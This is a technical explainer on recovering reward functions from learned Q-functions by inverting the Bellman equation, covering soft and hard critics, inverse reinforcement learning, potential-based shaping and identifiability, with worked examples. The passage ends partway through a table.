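# Recovering reward functions from learned Q-functions by inverting the Bellman equation

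## Rewards, values and critics

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a chess program or the controller of a robot arm, learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can over time. Many of its methods rely on a Q-function, which estimates the total future reward that follows a given action in a given situation. The Bellman equation, which goes back to Richard Bellman's work on dynamic programming in the 1950s, relates the reward for the present step to the rest of that total. Anyone who has a Q-function can therefore try to recover the present reward by subtracting the rest. The reliability of the result depends a good deal on whether the Q-function came from an agent that received rewards and learned to predict them, or from watching somebody act, with no reward on record.

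### Decision processes and returns

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function r, a discount γ between 0 and 1, and the dynamics P, which give the probability of each next state s′ after the agent takes action a in state s. "Markov" means that the state contains everything about the past that helps predict the future.

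Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes a battery-powered robot that collects empty cans. If the robot searches while its battery is low, it earns one point per can, unless the battery dies and somebody has to rescue it, in which case it loses 3 points. The reward depends on the next state as well as on the state and the action, but averaging over next states gives a function r(s,a) of state and action only. If the battery survives 80% of the time and the robot then collects two cans on average, r(low, search) = 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 3 = 1. Some writers go further and let the reward depend on the state alone, which certain methods of recovering rewards require.

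A policy π(a|s) gives the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. The return is the discounted sum of the rewards that follow, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + ⋯. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 10. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. Games and other tasks that end also fit this definition, because we can treat the end as a state that the agent never leaves and where every reward is 0.

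The value V(s) is the expected return from state s onward, and Q(s,a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s. Both depend on how the agent behaves afterwards.

### One equation in three versions

The return from now equals the reward from now plus γ times the return from the next step. Taking expectations gives the Bellman equation:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[V(s′)],

where s′ follows the dynamics P(·|s,a). A five-by-five grid in the same chapter shows it at work. From one square, A, every move pays 10 and carries the agent to a square near the edge, where an agent that moves at random keeps bumping into the wall at a cost of 1 each time. With γ = 0.9 the landing square has value −1.3, so A is worth 10 + 0.9 × (−1.3), or about 8.8. That is less than the reward the agent collects there, and the same sum run backwards returns the 10.

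The equation keeps this shape throughout the field. Its versions differ in how V comes from Q.

For a fixed policy, V is the average of Q over the actions the policy takes: V(s) = Σ π(a|s)Q(s,a). If a state has two actions with Q-values 2 and 1, an agent that chooses between them by tossing a fair coin has V = 1.5 in that state.

For the optimal policy, V(s) = max Q(s,a), which is 2 in the example. The agent always takes the best action, so its behaviour is random only where two actions tie.

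The third version changes what the agent is after. At each step it receives, on top of the reward, a bonus αH, where H = −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s) is the entropy of its action probabilities (a measure of how random they are) and α, the temperature, sets the size of the bonus. Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*, adopted this objective because they wanted agents that learn every good way of doing a task and keep exploring. To find the best policy, fix a state and choose the probabilities that maximise the average of Q plus αH. Setting the derivative to zero, with the probabilities held to a sum of 1, makes each probability proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/α). Putting those probabilities back into the objective gives the soft value:

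V(s) = α log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/α), and π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/α).

This rule for turning Q-values into probabilities is the softmax. In the example, at temperature 1, the agent takes the better action about 73% of the time. Its average Q is 1.73 and its entropy is 0.58, so its soft value is their sum, 2.31. As the temperature falls towards zero, the soft value approaches the ordinary maximum, 2. The difference Q(s,a) − V(s) is the soft advantage, which at temperature 1 equals the log of the action's probability. A policy that is not optimal also has a soft value, which is the average of Q(s,a) − α log π(a|s) over its actions.

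Kang (2026) notes in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that the soft value is never below the maximum Q-value and, at temperature 1, exceeds it by at most the log of the number of actions. Kang also proves that the soft equation has exactly one bounded solution. Applying the right-hand side to two different candidate Q-functions multiplies the largest gap between them by at most γ, so repeated application converges to the same Q-function from any starting guess. The same argument applies to the fixed-policy and optimal versions. The reward, dynamics and discount (and the policy, where it is fixed) therefore determine the Q-function uniquely.

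### Critics trained on observed rewards

In practice the agent rarely knows P and has to learn Q or V from experience. A network that estimates either one is a critic, and the standard way to train it is temporal-difference learning. After each step the learner compares its old estimate with a slightly better informed one, the reward it has just received plus the discounted value of the state it has just reached. It then moves the old estimate part of the way:

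V(s) ← V(s) + η[r + γV(s′) − V(s)],

where η is the step size and the bracket is the temporal-difference error. Sutton and Barto's chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* explains this with a drive home from work. The driver leaves the office expecting a 30-minute trip. Five minutes later, at the car, it is raining, and the driver now expects 35 minutes more. Counting minutes as the reward and leaving out the discount, the error is 5 + 35 − 30 = 10. A step size of one half raises the estimate for leaving the office to 35 at once, before anybody knows how the trip will end.

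Q-learning does the same for Q, with the maximum over next actions as the next value:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + η[r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)].

Estimates stored in a table with a separate entry for each state and action converge to the optimal Q-function if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the step size shrinks slowly enough. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) explains what changes when a neural network replaces the table. The learner adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared temporal-difference error over stored transitions. The network's output appears in both the prediction and the target, so the target moves as the network learns, and training can diverge. The common remedy is to compute the target from an older copy of the network and update that copy only occasionally. Deep Q-networks trained this way learned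 to play Atari games. Convergence proofs exist for them, though one that Rawat and Rust describe assumes that the network can represent the true Q-function.

Whoever builds the critic chooses which version of V goes into the target. Haarnoja and colleagues' soft Q-learning uses the soft value where Q-learning uses the maximum, and otherwise learns in much the same way from rewards that the environment supplies. The critic itself is only a table or a network of numbers and doesn't record which version of the equation produced it, so that information has to come from knowing how it was trained.

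### Q-functions inferred from behaviour

The other source of a Q-function is a record of decisions. Kang describes the usual data as a list of triples (state, action, next state) from an expert whose rewards nobody observed. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) means trying to infer a reward function from such data.

Inferring Q-values from behaviour requires an assumption about how the demonstrator chooses actions. Most methods assume the softmax rule. *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (Kang, Yoganarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) makes this its first formal assumption, stating that the agent follows the policy that is optimal for reward plus entropy. Choice frequencies then determine the differences between Q-values. If a demonstrator at temperature 1 picks one action 73% of the time and the other 27%, the Q-values differ by log(0.73/0.27), which is about 1.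 The values could be 2 and 1 or 12 and 11, which is one reason why many rewards fit the same behaviour.

Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, started from the reward. He wrote down a cost function with a few unknown parameters, guessed their values, solved the soft Bellman equation for Q, and computed how likely the observed decisions were under the resulting policy. He then adjusted the guess to maximize that likelihood. This method solves the equation again for every guess, which is slow when there are many states. Hotz and Miller (1993) avoided this by estimating the choice probabilities directly from the data and using them to calculate the differences in Q. *IQ-Learn* (Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) instead fits a single Q-function to the demonstrations, then computes both a policy and a reward from it by formula.

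A trained critic and an inferred Q-function can look identical, down to the network architecture, but only the critic learned from observed rewards. Those rewards fixed the level of its Q-values as well as their differences. If the subtraction gives a reward different from the one used in training, this points to imperfect training or to the wrong dynamics, discount or version of V. The level of the inferred Q-function comes from whatever extra assumption the method made, and more demonstrations of the same kind do not determine it. If the demonstrator did not choose by the softmax rule, even the differences are suspect. This distinction does not depend on whether the Bellman equation is soft or hard. Haarnoja and colleagues' critic is soft and learned from observed rewards, whereas Garg and colleagues' Q-function satisfies the same soft equation but was learned without them.

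### The same model in econometrics and machine learning

Rust studied Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, and decided each month which engines to replace. Rust had ten years of monthly data on 104 buses. In a footnote, he described the task as the "inverse" of the usual one because it meant inferring the objective from the decisions. Thirteen years later, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) introduced IRL to machine learning.

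Economists call such models dynamic discrete choice, and they have no entropy bonus. For each action, the decision maker sees a private shock ε(a) that adds to the action's payoff, and takes the action with the largest Q(s,a) + ε(a). The choices look random only to an observer who cannot see the shocks. Rust gave the shocks a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail), for which the largest of several independent draws is again a Gumbel draw. If the shocks have mean zero and unit scale, the average of the largest Q(s,a) + ε(a) is log Σ exp Q(s,a), which is the soft value at temperature 1. The probability that a given action has the largest sum is proportional to exp Q(s,a), which is the softmax policy at the same temperature.

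Brian Ziebart and colleagues derived the same formulas in a different way in 2008 and 2010. They looked for the most random policy whose average behaviour, measured by chosen features such as distance travelled, matches the demonstrator's. The solution is a softmax policy with a reward that is a weighted sum of the features. The method predicted nearly 80% of the routes taken by Pittsburgh taxi drivers in data held back from training.

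Kang proves the equivalence. For the same reward, dynamics and discount, the economists' model with mean-zero, unit-scale Gumbel shocks and the entropy model at temperature 1 have the same Q-function, the same policy and the same distribution of observed trajectories. Giving the shocks a different mean shifts every Q-value by the same constant and leaves the policy unchanged. No amount of observed behaviour can therefore distinguish the two models, though they explain that behaviour differently. In the economists' model, people always do what is best for them given things the observer cannot see, while in the entropy model they have a taste for acting randomly. Rawat and Rust doubt that people care about entropy for its own sake, which seems right for bus engines. The calculation of r is the same under either model, but in the economists' model r is only the part of the payoff that the recorded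 state accounts for.

Some models with a softmax use Q-values that satisfy the hard Bellman equation rather than the soft one, meaning the version with a maximum over actions. An early Bayesian form of IRL, from 2007, put such Q-values into the softmax, and so treated randomness as a mistake on the demonstrator's part.

### Why anyone wants the reward back

One use of recovering a reward function is to find out what a trained agent was rewarded for. Sutton and Barto warn against rewarding a chess program for capturing pieces, because it may learn to capture them even when that loses the game. Someone who has such a program and its critic, but not the code that computed its reward, would want to know whether the program was rewarded for captures or only for winning. High Q-values for captures are consistent with either.

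Another use is to learn what a demonstrator cares about. Rust wanted to know, among other things, how much weight Zurcher gave to the goodwill the company lost when a bus broke down, a cost not recorded in any ledger. Kang mentions health economists who study how physicians trade risk against benefit. Recovering rewards is also useful in engineering, because for many tasks nobody knows how to write the reward down. Rawat and Rust quote two examples from an earlier paper, cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to fit a route reward with 360 million parameters, and improved overall route quality by 16 to 24%.

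Retraining in a changed environment is the most demanding use of a recovered reward. Every value in a Q-function depends on the old dynamics and discount, so many values may be out of date when a road closes or a robot loses a motor, but the reward function may still hold. Ng and Russell, quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, called it "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Economists use the same idea to predict the effects of untried policies. Denmark has taxed new cars heavily for so long that its records hardly show how drivers would respond to a lower rate. Rawat and Rust describe a study that estimated drivers' preferences under the existing tax and then solved the model again under other rates. It found that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher tax on petrol would leave most Danes better off, raise more revenue from cars and cut carbon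 dioxide emissions.

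## Computing a reward from a Q-function

The Bellman equation turns rewards into Q-values. Moving one term to the other side turns Q-values into rewards:

recovered reward(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γE[V(s′)].

This map, the inverse Bellman operator, computes a reward from a Q-function, given the dynamics, the discount and a rule for computing V. Garg and colleagues defined it with the soft value, and credited two earlier methods with a similar operator. In *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) infer a Q-function from demonstrations, then use this subtraction to compute the reward. The simpler case is a critic that learned from observed rewards.

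### Why an exact Q-function has only one reward

An exact Q-function satisfies the Bellman equation for every state and action, so subtracting γE[V(s′)] from Q(s,a) leaves r(s,a). Two different rewards therefore cannot have the same Q-function, as long as the dynamics, the discount and the rule for V stay the same. Conversely, every reward has exactly one Q-function, by Kang's convergence argument. When the policy is fixed, matrix algebra gives an explicit formula for that Q-function.

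Start without the entropy bonus. Write the Q-values as a column with one entry per state-action pair, and do the same for the rewards. Let P^π be the square matrix whose entry for the pairs (s,a) and (s′,a′) is the probability that an agent which takes a in s lands in s′ and then takes a′. Multiplying the Q column by P^π gives the average next Q-value, so the inverse Bellman operator becomes

r = (I − γP^π)Q,

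where I is the identity matrix. Getting from r back to Q means inverting I − γP^π. Each row of P^π consists of probabilities that sum to 1, so multiplying by P^π only takes averages, and an average is never larger than the largest number in it. Multiplying by γP^π therefore leaves the largest entry of any column at no more than γ times its old size. Since γ is below 1, repeated multiplication shrinks everything towards zero and the following series converges:

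Q = r + γP^πr + γ²(P^π)²r + ⋯.

Multiplying the series by I − γP^π cancels every term except r, so the series equals (I − γP^π)⁻¹r. Its terms are the expected discounted rewards now, one step later, two steps later and so on, and their sum is the Q-function by definition.

*Inverse Preference Learning* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2023) proves the result in this form. Garg and colleagues had already proved it with the entropy bonus, at temperature 1. With the bonus, the next value is the average of Q − α log π, and the operator becomes r = (I − γP^π)Q + γαP^π log π. The extra term depends only on the policy, so for a fixed policy it is a fixed vector and the same matrix inverse works. *SequenceMatch* (Cundy and Ermon, 2023) extends the proof to infinitely many states, because its states are pieces of text of any length. With infinitely many states, the rewards and Q-values should be bounded, as they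 are in the version of the result in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025).

If V is the maximum of Q over actions, or the soft value of the best policy, the policy depends on Q, so no single matrix converts every Q-function to its reward. Kang's argument still applies, so rewards and Q-functions still correspond one to one.

Anyone who has an exact critic and knows P, γ and the policy can therefore recover the reward unambiguously. But the same result means that the operator returns a reward for any Q-function, even a table of random numbers or the output of an untrained network. That reward is the one for which those values are exactly right. The calculation cannot show whether the recovered reward is the true one, so confidence in it has to come from knowing how the critic learned.

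### A two-state example

An example problem has two states, A and B, and a discount of 0.9. In A, the action "wait" gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The action "go" gives a reward of 0 and leads to B with probability 0.8; otherwise the episode ends. In B, "collect" gives a reward of 10 and "leave" gives 0, and both end the episode. The agent acts optimally, so V is the maximum Q-value in each state. Therefore V(B) = 10, and the average next-state value after "go" is 0.8 × 10 = 8.

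| State and action | Q | γE[V(s′)] | Recovered reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, wait | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A, go | 7.2 | 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 | 0 |
| B, collect | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| B, leave | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The subtraction gives the correct reward in every row. Going has by far the higher Q-value in A even though its reward is zero, so someone who looked only at the Q-values might well conclude that training rewarded it. In the other three rows the episode ends immediately, so the Q-value equals the reward. Computing the reward there doesn't require the dynamics, the discount or V, which makes final steps a good place to start with a real critic too.

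In practice we often have a log of transitions and no table of probabilities. Garg and colleagues apply the formula to single transitions, as Q(s,a) − γV(s′). In the example, a trip that reaches B gives 7.2 − 9 = −1.8, and a trip that ends early gives 7.2. Nobody paid either of those rewards. Their average is right, since 0.8 × (−1.8) + 0.2 × 7.2 = 0, so it takes many transitions from the same state and action, or a simulator, to get a usable number. (If the simulator has the wrong dynamics, the average will be wrong as well.)

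This is also the most that can be recovered when the true reward depends on the next state. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove that a Q-function determines such a reward only up to changes that preserve its average over next states. Their theorem covers fixed-policy, optimal and soft Q-functions. For the can-collecting robot, we could use an exact critic to recover the average reward of 1 for searching on a low battery, but not the reward of −3 for a rescue. This ambiguity does not arise if the reward depends only on state and action.

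### Which V to subtract

The V subtracted to recover the reward should be the same V that the training rule added. Hejna and Sadigh do this in an algorithm that learns from people's choices between pairs of short clips of behaviour. The usual approach fits a reward network to those choices and then trains an agent on the network's output. Hejna and Sadigh leave out the reward network, compute the reward that the critic implies, and adjust the critic until the implied rewards fit the choices. For the subtraction, they estimate the value of the next state in the same way as the reinforcement learning method they run alongside.

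The value of the next state is simple to compute in Q-learning, which uses the maximum Q-value over actions, and in soft Q-learning, which uses the soft value. Robots usually need a different method because their actions are continuous quantities, such as motor torques, and a program cannot compare all of them. Actor-critic methods train a second network, the actor, to choose actions, and the critic evaluates the actor's behavior.

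One such method is TD3, introduced in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018). Its actor picks a single action in each state, and the training target adds small, bounded random noise to that action (*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). The critic therefore estimates the value of slightly noisy behaviour, so the subtraction should average over the same noise. Another common method, soft actor-critic, has a random actor and an entropy bonus. *Moderate Actor-Critic Methods* (2025) gives the next value in soft actor-critic as the smaller of two critics' estimates minus α log π, for an action sampled from the actor.

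| Training method | Next value to subtract |
|---|---|
| Evaluating a fixed policy | average of Q over the policy's actions |
| Q-learning and deep Q-networks | maximum of Q |
| Soft Q-learning | α log Σ exp(Q/α) |
| TD3 | smaller of two critics, averaged over noise around the actor's action |
| Soft actor-critic | smaller of two critics minus α log π, averaged over the actor's actions |

*Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018) adjusts the temperature α during training to keep the policy's randomness near a chosen level, so the value in the configuration file may be only the starting point. The reward calculation should use the value from the end of training.

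Subtracting a different next-state value from the one the critic was trained with shifts the recovered reward by γ times the difference between the two values. Suppose γ = 0.9 and an action always leads to a state with two equally good actions, each worth 10. The maximum is 10, and the soft value at temperature 1 is log(2 × exp(10)) = 10 + log 2, or about 10.69. If the critic was trained with the maximum and we subtract the soft value, the recovered reward is too low by 0.9 × log 2, or about 0.62; if it was trained with the soft value and we subtract the maximum, the reward is too high by the same amount. With 18 equally good actions, the error would be about 2.6, which is large if the rewards are around 1.

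Mistaking a fixed policy's Q-function for the optimal one can be worse. Suppose the critic in the two-state example had evaluated an agent that chooses its action in B by tossing a coin. Then V(B) would be 5 and Q(A,go) would be 0.9 × 0.8 × 5 = 3.6. Subtracting the discounted average value gives the correct reward, 0. Subtracting the discounted maximum gives 3.6 − 7.2 = −3.6, which wrongly penalizes going.

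These errors are hard to spot because they vary from state to state. Inverting a soft critic with the maximum gives a reward that seems to favor actions leading to states with several good options. This preference comes from the entropy bonus, but it is easy to misread as a reward for keeping options open. Subtracting the plain average of Q under the soft policy is a legitimate way to keep the bonus in. It returns r plus γα times the expected entropy at the next state, which is the task reward plus the bonus for acting randomly one step later. This is a sensible quantity as long as nobody mistakes it for the task reward alone.

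### Two critics and an older copy

Fujimoto and colleagues train two critics because a single one tends to overestimate. They showed this by comparing a critic's average estimate over 10,000 states with the returns the agent then collected over 1,000 episodes. To correct this, they use the smaller of the two estimates as the next value and train both critics towards the same target. They acknowledge that this may make the estimates too low.

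The bias does not affect the recovered reward if we subtract the same biased estimate that the target used. Suppose the two critics' estimates of the next state's value are 10 and 9.5. The target is r + 0.9 × 9.5, so subtracting 0.9 × 9.5 returns r. Subtracting 0.9 × 10 returns r − 0.45, even if 10 is the better estimate of the future. With a random actor, we should take the smaller estimate for each sampled action before averaging, because the target also takes the minimum for each action. Not every program uses the minimum, and *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2026) does not specify in its algorithm listing how to combine the two critics.

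Having two critics also allows a check that takes little extra computation. Both learned from the same target, so inverting each of them with the same next value should give the same reward, and any gap between the two rewards means at least one critic is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence that the critics are right, because they share their data and could make the same error.

The next value usually comes from older copies of the critics, called target networks. Some programs overwrite the copy with the current weights at fixed intervals, while others, including the version of soft actor-critic in *SACn* (2025), keep a running average of the weights. Once training has settled, the copy and the current critic agree, so either can be used. Before that, taking Q from the current critic and the next value from the copy works better, because those are the two sides of the Bellman equation that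 training was bringing together. With periodic copying, a model saved shortly before the copy is overwritten is more useful than one saved just after, because overwriting removes the old weights used to train the current critic.

Even then the match is never perfect. Every real critic leaves some Bellman residual, and that goes straight into the recovered reward.

### Endings and time limits

When an episode truly ends, no more rewards follow, so the target is r alone and we subtract nothing. Training often also cuts an episode short at a time limit so that the agent can start again somewhere else, even though more rewards could have followed from the last state. Pardo et al. (2017) argue in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* that if the task itself has no deadline, the target at a timeout should still include γV(s′). For a critic trained this way, we subtract γV(s′) at timeouts too.

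They also describe what happens when the training code treats timeouts as endings, which they call a common mistake. The same action in the same state then has the target r on some occasions and r + γV(s′) on others, and the critic settles on an average. Their example is a grid with two goals, worth 50 and 20, where each move costs 1, episodes last at most three steps and γ is 0.99. A cell next to the larger goal has value 49. From one cell further out, a third of the moves towards that cell happen on the last step, so the critic learns

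Q = −1 + (2/3) × 0.99 × 49 = 31.34.

The usual subtraction gives 31.34 − 48.51 = −17.17 as the reward for a move whose true reward is −1. Subtracting only two thirds of the discounted value would give the right answer, but that fraction is hard to know for a real critic because it depends on how the agent moved during training. For example, the episode ends in a given state once every T steps if the agent stands still there for whole episodes of T steps, but never if the agent always leaves immediately.

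If the task does have a deadline, Pardo and colleagues recommend including the remaining time in the agent's state. A timeout is then a true ending. Before then, the next value is the value of the next state with one fewer step remaining.

So we need to know how the code handled timeouts. *Gymnasium* (2024), which describes a standard interface for training environments, distinguishes endings that are part of the task from those caused only by a time limit. Many programs store an ending flag with each transition, but the flag helps only if we know whether it covers timeouts. *Learning to Locomote* (2020), on simulated walking, notes that researchers often overlook this choice or leave it undocumented.

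Sometimes the agent continues to receive reward after reaching the final state. *LS-IQ* (2023) gives such a state the value r/(1 − γ), the discounted sum of its reward r over all future steps. With a reward of 1 per step and γ = 0.9, that value is 10, so computing the reward for the last step before the final state requires subtracting 0.9 × 10 = 9 from the Q-value, where most programs would subtract nothing.

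### What the recovered reward describes

Even a careful inversion recovers only the reward that the training code put into the target, which may differ from the one the environment supplied. Suppose that in the two-state example the code limits every reward to the range from −1 to 1, as programmers sometimes do to keep training stable. Collecting then earns a reward of 1 instead of 10, Q(A,go) falls to 0.72, and the agent prefers to wait. Inverting this critic gives 1 for waiting and 1 for collecting. Both values match the training signal, but no calculation on the critic can recover the original 10.

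Scaling does less damage. If the code divides every reward by 10, the agent still goes to B, and anyone who knows the factor can reverse the scaling. Bonuses are harder to remove, because the critic is trained only on the sum. A benchmark that Pardo and colleagues used includes a bonus for staying alive, and one of their agents, trained without discounting, learned to stay in place and collect it. A Q-function trained on that benchmark would yield only the sum of the bonus and the reward for moving forward. If the code also adds a bonus for exploring and reduces it during training, the targets come from a series of different reward functions. The recovered reward will be some mixture of them, probably closer to the later ones.

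Recovering a reward reveals what the code rewarded, but not necessarily what its designer wanted. If we inverted the critic of the chess program in Sutton and Barto's warning and found that each capture earns a reward of 1, we still wouldn't know whether the designer cared about captures for their own sake. Hejna and Sadigh point out that even carefully engineered rewards can lead to behaviour that nobody wanted. A perfect recovery then reproduces the designer's mistake, which is what somebody trying to find the mistake needs. Where the reward came from a network fitted to people's choices, recovery returns that network's output, including whatever it got wrong about those people.

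We also can't tell from the recovered reward alone what the trained agent is trying to achieve. A Q-learning agent chooses its actions by comparing Q-values, but in an actor-critic method the actor chooses them, and it can run without the critic after training. The actor may have learned to take only some of the actions the critic rates highly, or it may have learned habits that earned reward in training but do something else in a new setting. The recovered reward is good evidence of what training reinforced, but we also have to study the policy to learn what the agent will pursue in other settings.

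## Why behaviour leaves the reward partly undetermined

An exact critic determines a single reward function. An observer who can only watch the agent choose has to infer the Q-values first, but choices depend only on how the Q-values in a state compare with one another. Adding 5 to every Q-value in one state would not change the agent's choices there, but it would change the rewards that the inverse Bellman operator returns for actions taken in that state and for actions that lead to it.

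### Potential-based shaping

In machine learning, work on speeding up training produced a simple recipe for changing a reward without changing the best behaviour. Programmers often add bonuses for progress, and a careless bonus can ruin the task. A robot that earns a point for every step towards a door, and loses nothing for steps away from it, may do best by pacing back and forth. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known bugs to bonuses of the wrong form and proved that another form is always safe. Pick any function Φ of the state, the potential, and for each move from s to s′ add

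γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward. The robot now pays for steps away from the door roughly what it earns for steps towards it. Along a path s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted bonuses are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + ⋯

and neighbouring terms cancel. After T steps only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains, as Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, point out, and the first part fades away as T grows if Φ is bounded and γ is below 1. The agent doesn't choose where it starts, so the bonus changes the return of every policy by the same amount. If episodes can end, Φ has to be 0 at the end, because otherwise the leftover would depend on when the episode stopped.

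The same result follows from the Q-function, in a way that covers random policies too. Replace Q(s,a) by Q(s,a) − Φ(s). The average of Q over a fixed policy's actions falls by Φ(s), and so does the maximum. So does the soft value, because the common factor comes out of the sum:

α log Σ exp((Q(s,a) − Φ(s))/α) = α log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/α) − Φ(s).

Whichever version of V we use, the inverse Bellman operator now returns

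Q(s,a) − Φ(s) − γE[V(s′) − Φ(s′)] = r(s,a) + γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s).

Subtracting a function Φ(s) from Q(s, a) shifts the recovered reward by γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s), the average shaping bonus. The policy stays the same, because the best action in each state doesn't change and the softmax policy depends only on Q − V.

In the two-state example, let Φ(B) = 5 and Φ = 0 elsewhere. The reward for going rises by 0.9 × 0.8 × 5 = 3.6, and both rewards in B fall by 5.

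| State and action | Original reward | Original Q | Shaped reward | Shaped Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, wait | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A, go | 0 | 7.2 | 3.6 | 7.2 |
| B, collect | 10 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| B, leave | 0 | 0 | −5 | −5 |

An agent trained on either reward goes to B and collects. Someone who read only the shaped reward would conclude that the agent values the trip itself and dislikes leaving B empty-handed, but the original reward is zero for both.

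Watching the agent while it is still learning may not help either. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora compares a learner that receives the shaping bonus with one that doesn't but starts with Q-values equal to Φ. Both make the same updates, and for a broad class of policies their behaviour is indistinguishable. An observer who doesn't know the initial Q-values therefore can't tell whether the reward was shaped or the Q-values started at Φ.

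Adding a constant c to every reward is a special case of shaping, with Φ = −c/(1 − γ) in every state, but only if the task never ends. The two-state example does end, and going adds another step before it does. Because that step also earns the bonus, an extra point per step widens the gap between the Q-values for going and waiting from 6.2 to 6.92.

Ng and colleagues also proved that, conversely, a bonus that is safe under all possible dynamics must be a shaping bonus. Jenner and colleagues show that this stays true when we know that some moves are impossible, as in a maze with walls, provided that wherever a state has two possible successors, different actions could lead to them. But an observer usually watches an agent under one set of dynamics and needs to know which rewards fit the behaviour there.

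### Why softmax behaviour hides nothing else

For an agent that follows the softmax rule, shaping accounts for all of the ambiguity. Economists had reached this result earlier. In *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, Magnac and Thesmar (2002) studied a decision maker over two periods and allowed the private shocks to have any known distribution, so the softmax is one case. Once they fixed the discount, the shock distribution, and the present and future payoffs from one reference action, exactly one set of payoffs for the other actions fit the observed choices. Different choices for these fixed quantities give another set that fits equally well.

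Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, put the result in the language of entropy bonuses. Take any policy π that gives every action a positive probability, and any function v of the state. Exactly one reward makes π the soft-optimal policy and v its soft value:

r(s,a) = α log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)].

The proof is short once we know that the soft Bellman equation has a single solution. If some reward has policy π and value v, the softmax rule gives Q(s,a) = v(s) + α log π(a|s), and subtracting γE[v(s′)] gives the formula. So there is at most one such reward. To see that it works, start from the same Q and compute its soft value:

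α log Σ exp(v(s)/α) π(a|s) = v(s) + α log Σ π(a|s) = v(s),

since the probabilities sum to 1. This Q therefore solves the soft Bellman equation for r. No other bounded function does, so v is the optimal soft value and π the optimal policy.

Now suppose two rewards r₁ and r₂ lead to the same policy, with soft values V₁ and V₂. Write the formula for each and subtract. The log-probabilities cancel, leaving

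r₂(s,a) − r₁(s,a) = γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s), where Φ = V₁ − V₂.

The two rewards differ by a shaping term whose potential is the difference between their value functions. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends results of this kind to continuous states and actions, for tasks with a fixed number of steps.

Cao and colleagues also give a way to count how many numbers behaviour leaves undetermined. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards to find. The action probabilities in each state sum to 1, so a policy provides only n(k − 1) independent numbers, which leaves n undetermined, one for each state. The two-state example has four rewards and two independent probabilities. Behaviour does not determine V(A) or V(B), but once we choose them, all four rewards follow.

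An agent that has the original rewards and follows the softmax rule at temperature 1 waits in A about 0.2% of the time and leaves B empty-handed about once in 22,000 visits. If we choose v = 0 everywhere, the formula gives rewards of −6.2 for waiting, −10 for leaving and almost exactly 0 for going and collecting. These rewards penalise two actions and give almost nothing for the others, yet they produce exactly the same behaviour as the original rewards, which give 10 points in B. The same four rewards also produce this behaviour in an agent with γ = 0, which ignores the future. Magnac and Thesmar, crediting Charles Manski, make the general point that any record of choices that fits a forward-looking model also fits a model of someone who never looks ahead.

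All of this assumes that the temperature α is known. The policy depends on Q/α, so doubling both the rewards and α leaves behaviour unchanged. If α is unknown, the scale of the rewards therefore cannot be determined from behaviour.

### What other kinds of data determine

An agent that always takes the best action reveals less about its reward than one that sometimes takes worse actions. In the two-state example, the first agent always goes and collects, so we can infer that waiting is worth less than going, but not how much less. With V(A) = 7.2 and V(B) = 10 held fixed, the reward for waiting could be 7 or −1,000, and the reward for leaving could be anything below 10. A softmax agent at temperature 1 would wait about 45% of the time if the reward for waiting were 7, so we could estimate the difference in value from how often it waits.

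Skalse and colleagues show that a reward has a given set of optimal actions exactly when some function Ψ of the state makes r(s,a) + γE[Ψ(s′)] equal to Ψ(s) for those actions and lower than Ψ(s) for all others. Shaping and positive scaling preserve this condition, as do many other changes to the reward. Cao and colleagues mention the cruder example of a task that never ends and gives the same reward everywhere, which makes every action optimal. They also mention a reward of 1 for whatever the demonstrator does and 0 for everything else, which makes the demonstrator's behaviour optimal as long as it is consistent.

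Skalse and colleagues compare several kinds of data by asking what each would determine about the reward if we had unlimited data and knew the dynamics and the discount. The table omits the rewards of transitions that are impossible or that no episode can reach, which most of these sources leave undetermined.

| What we observe | Changes to the reward that would go unnoticed |
|---|---|
| Q-function: fixed-policy, optimal or soft | none, if the reward depends only on state and action |
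| Softmax policy, based on soft or hard Q-values | shaping |
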